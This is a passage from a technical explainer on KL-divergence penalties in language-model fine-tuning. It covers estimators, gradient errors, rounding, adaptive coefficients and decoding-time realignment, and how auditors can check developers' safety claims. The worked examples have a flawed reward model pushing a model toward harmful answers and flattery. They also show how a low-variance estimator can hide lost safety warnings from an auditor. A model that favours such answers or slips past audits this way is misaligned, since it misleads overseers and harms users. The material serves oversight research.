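Developers can't sum the KL divergence over every possible response, so they estimate it from responses the new model generates. Let $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled response $y$. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three estimators. The simplest is the log ratio, $-\ln\rho$, and the second is half its square. The third adds $\rho - 1$ to the log ratio, which leaves the average unchanged because $\rho$ has a mean of one, but often reduces the variance.

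In the opening example, the old model refuses 99% of the time and the new one 90%, and the true KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.144 nats.

| Estimator | If the sample refuses | If it complies | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln\rho$ | −0.095 | 2.303 | 0.144 | 0.72 |
| $\tfrac12(\ln\rho)^2$ | 0.005 | 2.651 | 0.269 | 0.79 |
| $\rho - 1 - \ln\rho$ | 0.005 | 1.403 | 0.144 | 0.42 |

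The log ratio and the third estimator, which practitioners call the low-variance estimator, are unbiased, while the squared estimator is 86% too high on average. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 2,500 samples with the log ratio and 840 with the low-variance estimator.

With only ten samples, there is a 35% chance that all ten are refusals. The log-ratio estimate is then −0.095 nats, and the auditor can tell something is wrong because KL divergence cannot be negative. The low-variance estimate is 0.005 nats, which is far too small but looks reasonable.

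Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the log ratio had a standard deviation 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for the squared and low-variance estimators. At 0.5 nats, the log ratio's standard deviation was 2 times the true value and the low-variance estimator's was 1.7 times. The low-variance estimator therefore reduces noise most when the models are close. The squared estimator's bias rose from 0.2% at the smaller divergence to 25% at the larger one.

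*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that the low-variance estimator can also be much worse than the log ratio, and shows that its variance can be unbounded. The danger arises when training has nearly eliminated something the reference model used to do. Suppose the reference adds a safety warning to 10% of its answers and the new model adds one to only one answer in a million. The true divergence is 0.105 nats. A sample of 10,000 answers from the new model has a 99% chance of containing no warnings. In that case, the log ratio gives about 0.105, while the low-variance estimator gives 0.005. The estimator's average is still correct, but only because one answer in a million contributes about 100,000 nats. An auditor who relied on it would probably miss the lost warnings.

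Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator, which calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response and adds up the results. This is possible because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than the log ratio's. If the first token determines whether the model refuses, a single response is enough to measure the full 0.144 nats for that decision. Chance still affects the total for longer responses, because the sampled text determines which later positions the calculation covers. In tests on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, this estimator was the most stable of those they compared.

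The PyTorch machine-learning library's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* cautions that the low-variance estimator is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the model being measured. On other text, such as a fixed set of reference answers, its average does not equal the KL divergence in either direction.

### When code applies a different penalty

An accurate estimate of the divergence can still make a poor penalty. Training needs the gradient, which indicates how to change the model's weights to reduce the divergence. Changing the weights alters both the value the estimator gives a sampled response and how often the model produces that response. If a developer puts the estimator directly into the loss, automatic differentiation, the standard way to compute gradients, captures only the first effect.

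For the log ratio, the result is no penalty at all:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\nabla \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)} = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

If an implementation differentiates the KL estimates incorrectly, raising β can add random noise to the updates without pulling the model towards its reference. Tang and Munos (2025) describe this error and several related ones in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and believe these errors affect popular open-source projects such as TRL and Open Instruct. *$f$-Trajectory Balance* (2026) repeats their finding that many open-source implementations differentiated the estimates incorrectly at the time.

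Differentiating the low-variance estimator gives the gradient of the forward KL, as explained in the discussion of DeepSeek-V3.2's correction. The squared estimator gives a biased measurement of the reverse KL, but differentiating it gives the correct gradient. A developer can therefore report a sound KL figure from one estimator while training with the wrong penalty, or report a biased figure while training with the right one.

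The direction of the penalty can matter a great deal for safety. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy under a forward KL penalty as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{m - r(y)},$$

where the constant $m$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the flawed-reward example at β = 0.5, the reverse KL penalty in the written objective allows a harmful-answer rate of 5.2%. With the forward KL, the rate is 75%, because the forward KL does little to discourage making a rare response common.

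Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001 and found that the correct and reversed penalties gave similar rewards at each level of divergence. They suggest that the two directions nearly coincide when the models are close. A difference appeared when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while the gradient from the low-variance estimator did little to reduce it.

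Many implementations also calculate each token's penalty separately, without accounting for how that token changes what comes later. For example, beginning an answer with "Sure" may add little divergence by itself but lead to text that the reference model would rarely generate. Accounting for these later effects reduced the divergence faster in the imitation experiment.

A developer can avoid differentiating the estimate by subtracting it from the reward. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared both placements while training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics:

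| Estimator and placement | Correct gradient on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| Log ratio in the loss | No | Unstable |
| Low-variance estimator in the reward | No | Collapsed |
| Low-variance estimator in the loss | No | Stable |

The configuration with the correct gradient also did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. None of these tests measured safety. Stable training is weak evidence that the code applies the intended penalty, since training ran smoothly with the low-variance estimator in the loss even though it applied a different one. None of the four configurations gives the correct gradient when the responses come from an outdated version of the policy, as often happens in large training systems.

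An auditor should ask for the value of β, which KL estimator was used, and where it was applied. The auditor can also compare short training runs at several values of β. If a much larger β does not reduce the divergence, the penalty is probably not working.

### Rounding errors

Even a correct formula for KL divergence can give a wrong answer when two models are nearly identical. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount $\delta$, their KL divergence is typically of order $\delta^2$, but standard formulas compute it as the difference between much larger numbers. For one simple family of distributions, the divergence is $r - 1 - \ln r$, where $r$ is the ratio of their parameters. At $r = 1.0001$, the true value is about $5\times10^{-9}$, but if 32-bit arithmetic computes $r - \ln r$ first, it rounds the result to 1 and returns a divergence of zero.

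*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested PyTorch's KL functions on 8.5 million inputs. Among simple families of distributions, more than 85% of the 32-bit results were wrong by at least 1% when the true divergence was near $10^{-7}$ nats. With 16-bit numbers, errors became that common near $10^{-3}$ nats. At still smaller divergences, about 30% of results were negative. Replacing negative values with zero, which is the usual advice, hides the most obvious errors and leaves the wrong positive values in place.

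This would affect an audit that relies on a very small divergence as evidence, such as when a developer might claim that a compressed release behaves like the model that evaluators tested. Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with two copies compressed to 8 bits per weight. PyTorch's usual function underestimated the average divergence by 19% for one copy and 4% for the other. With one averaging option, it returned exactly zero for both. Fixing the function alone did not correct the results, because the probabilities passed to it had already lost precision through rounding. Calculating the divergence directly from the logits gave the right values.

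Running the same model in two ways can also produce slightly different probabilities. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the divergence between generating text with stored intermediate results and recomputing everything was about 0.001 nats per token. Over 10,000 tokens, that would add up to roughly 10 nats, as much as many total KL budgets allow. An auditor should score both models with the same software and number format.

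Ordinary fine-tuning is much less vulnerable. With 32-bit log probabilities, the sampled estimators that developers use in reinforcement learning were accurate to within eight parts in a million for divergences between 0.001 and 0.014 nats. Yang and colleagues also found no consistent effect when they trained a model on a task with a KL penalty towards the original. They did find one when they trained an exact copy of a model with no objective except matching the original. The copy should not have changed, but rounding errors moved it about 0.1 nats from the original and changed its most likely next token 13% of the time.

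### What log ratios reveal about the reward

Direct preference optimisation relies on the fact that the formula for the optimal policy also works in reverse. For two responses to the same prompt,

$$r(a) - r(b) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} - \ln\frac{\pi^*(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\right].$$

An auditor can use this relation to estimate a reward that the developers have not disclosed.

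In the flawed-reward example at β = 0.5, training raises the probability of the harmful answer from 0.1% to 5.2% and lowers the probability of a refusal from 99.9% to 94.8%. The log ratios are 3.95 and −0.05, a difference of 4. Multiplying that difference by β recovers the 2 points by which the reward model overrated the harmful answer.

An auditor could look for a broader tendency by writing pairs of answers that differ in one trait, such as a flattering and a frank review of the same essay. If the flattering answers gain an average of 3 nats more log-probability than the frank ones, training appears to have favoured flattery by 3β points of reward. The calculation needs the probabilities from both checkpoints but no access to the reward model. Without β, the auditor can still tell which trait training favoured, but not by how many points. The auditor has to compare answers to the same prompt,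 because $Z$ differs between prompts and is unknown.

The inference is uncertain because trained models are not optimal policies. In the same example, policies with harmful-answer rates of 0.1% and 13% score almost as well as the optimal one. An auditor would infer from the 0.1% rate that the reward model scores the two answers equally, and from the 13% rate that it scores the harmful answer 2.5 points higher. If the code applied the forward KL by mistake, the harmful-answer rate would be 75%, and the auditor would infer a difference of 4 points, twice the true value.

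Log ratios can also combine several influences. If training used a safety cost, the auditor can recover only the combination $r - \lambda c$. After two stages of training with different rewards, comparing the final model with the first reference gives $r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2$, and the auditor needs the intermediate checkpoint to separate the two terms. An answer that neither model would normally write is weak evidence, because its log ratio may reflect how training changed the model's general style, and long answers accumulate many such small changes. The auditor can partly guard against this by wording each answer in several ways.

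A positive implied reward for harmful answers is therefore a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove that the developers' reward model had that preference.

### Adjusting β during training

If developers choose a KL target instead of a coefficient, an algorithm can adjust β as training proceeds. A simple rule is

$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k\left[1 + \eta\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_k - K}{K},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\right],$$

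where $\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_k$ is the latest estimate and the clip function keeps the relative error between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats, a measured divergence of 15 and $\eta = 0.1$, one update raises β by 2%. It takes 35 such updates to double it.

When β is adjusted during training to meet a KL target, its history is more informative than its final value. If β keeps rising, the model is still exceeding the target, perhaps because the reward strongly favours behaviour far from the reference model's. The cause could also be that the code puts the log ratio in the loss, in which case a larger β adds only noise. Errors in the KL estimate affect β too. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm relaxes the penalty.

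This rule also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, which encourages the model to diverge all the way to the target, as in the runs that worried Kwa and colleagues. For safety, an upper limit is better than a target. An algorithm that enforces a limit can let β fall to zero, but nothing in it pushes the model away from its reference once the reward stops improving.

### Reading a multiplier as a price

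A safety cost's multiplier λ is the rate at which the best achievable objective, reward minus the KL penalty, falls as the limit on the average cost is tightened. Suppose that the harmful answer in the flawed-reward example has a cost of 1 and a refusal has a cost of 0. With β = 0.5 and a limit of 0.73%, λ is 1 at the optimum, so lowering the limit by 0.1 percentage points reduces the objective by about 0.001. The multiplier rises as the limit tightens, to 2 at a limit of 0.1% and 4 at 0.002%.

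Developers could use such figures to decide whether a stricter limit is worth its effect on helpfulness. A multiplier of zero means the limit has no effect and tightening it slightly would not reduce helpfulness. A multiplier that keeps growing suggests the model cannot meet the limit, or that training has not yet achieved this.

However, the multiplier measures how much proxy reward the model gives up when the limit is tightened. In this example, the lost reward is the reward model's mistaken bonus for a harmful answer, so users lose nothing of value under the stricter limit. A high multiplier may therefore mean that safety conflicts with helpfulness, or that the reward model overrates harmful answers. Reading some of the answers that the limit suppresses would help distinguish the two.

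### Changing β after training

Finding a good β normally means training several models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, approximate the results of different coefficients with just two models, the reference and one model trained at a known β. Dividing β by a factor $s$ raises $e^{r/\beta}$ to the power $s$, so the new optimal policy satisfies

$$\pi^*_{\beta/s}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left[\frac{\pi^*_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]^s.$$

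Liu and colleagues apply this one token at a time by mixing the two models' logits:

$$h_{\text{mixed}} = s\,h_{\text{trained}} + (1-s)\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

Setting $s = 0$ gives the reference model, and $s = 1$ gives the trained model. Setting $s = 2$ approximates training with half the KL coefficient.

Take the unsafe reference from earlier, which complies with 60% of harmful requests. Suppose its choice depends on the first token, with a logit of 0.405 for complying and 0 for refusing. Training at β = 0.5, with refusal scoring 1 point higher, lowers the logit for complying to −1.595, and the model complies 17% of the time. With $s = 2$, the mixed logit is

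$$2\times(-1.595) + (1-2)\times 0.405 = -3.595,$$

which corresponds to 2.7% compliance. Other values of $s$ give:

| s | Equivalent β | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No training | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.0% |

The same method can expose a flawed reward. If the trained model gives a harmful answer 5.2% of the time because the reward model overrates it, setting $s = 2$ raises the rate to 75%. An auditor could use this to find behaviours that are still uncommon but would have become dominant under a weaker penalty.

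The mixture is exact for a single choice but only approximate for longer responses. Suppose the trained model is equally likely to begin with either of two words. The first can lead to an excellent answer or a terrible one, and the second always leads to a fairly good one. A smaller β should favour the first word, because it gives much more weight to the excellent answer. But both models may give the two words equal probability at the first token, in which case mixing their logits leaves the words equally likely.

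Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by retraining models at other coefficients. In one experiment, they trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then used mixing to approximate models trained at coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. A PaLM 2 model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models performed similarly, and both showed that a coefficient below 0.1 worked better. The comparison covered summary quality, so it doesn't establish that mixing accurately predicts rare harmful answers.

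They also asked mixtures of two Zephyr-7B models how to make a fake credit card. The reference model gave instructions, and the fully trained model advised against it. At $s = 10$, the mixture still objected, but its text was becoming incoherent. When asked to rewrite a list of arguments without adding any, the model copied them word for word at large values of $s$.

Running both models doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Developers can use mixing to find a promising coefficient, then retrain only at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an alternative, which trains a single model to match the mixed distribution.

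### Whether formal objectives are easier to audit

A written objective makes some claims easy to refute. If developers state that a model stayed within 10 nats of a given checkpoint on a given set of prompts, an auditor with both models can measure the divergence and might find that it was 14. A general statement that training preserved safety can't be checked this way because it includes no figure.

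A KL figure may not show how safe a model is, because it measures only how far the model has moved from its reference model. Two developers could report identical KL records even if one reference model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and the other complies with 60%. Formal records are easier to audit only when they come with the reference model, the reward scale and results for individual prompts.

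Auditors still have to test the model's behaviour. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 attempts on a given mix of prompts, they need about 3,000 responses without a failure. KL measurements can help them decide where to collect those responses, for example on dangerous prompts that the reference model refused and where the new model has diverged most from it. An auditor with access only to a chat interface can collect the responses but cannot calculate the divergence, which requires token probabilities from both models. Checkpoints are therefore more useful to an auditor than the developer's logs, because the auditor can use them to recompute the reported figures and to measure the divergence on prompts the developer never tried.
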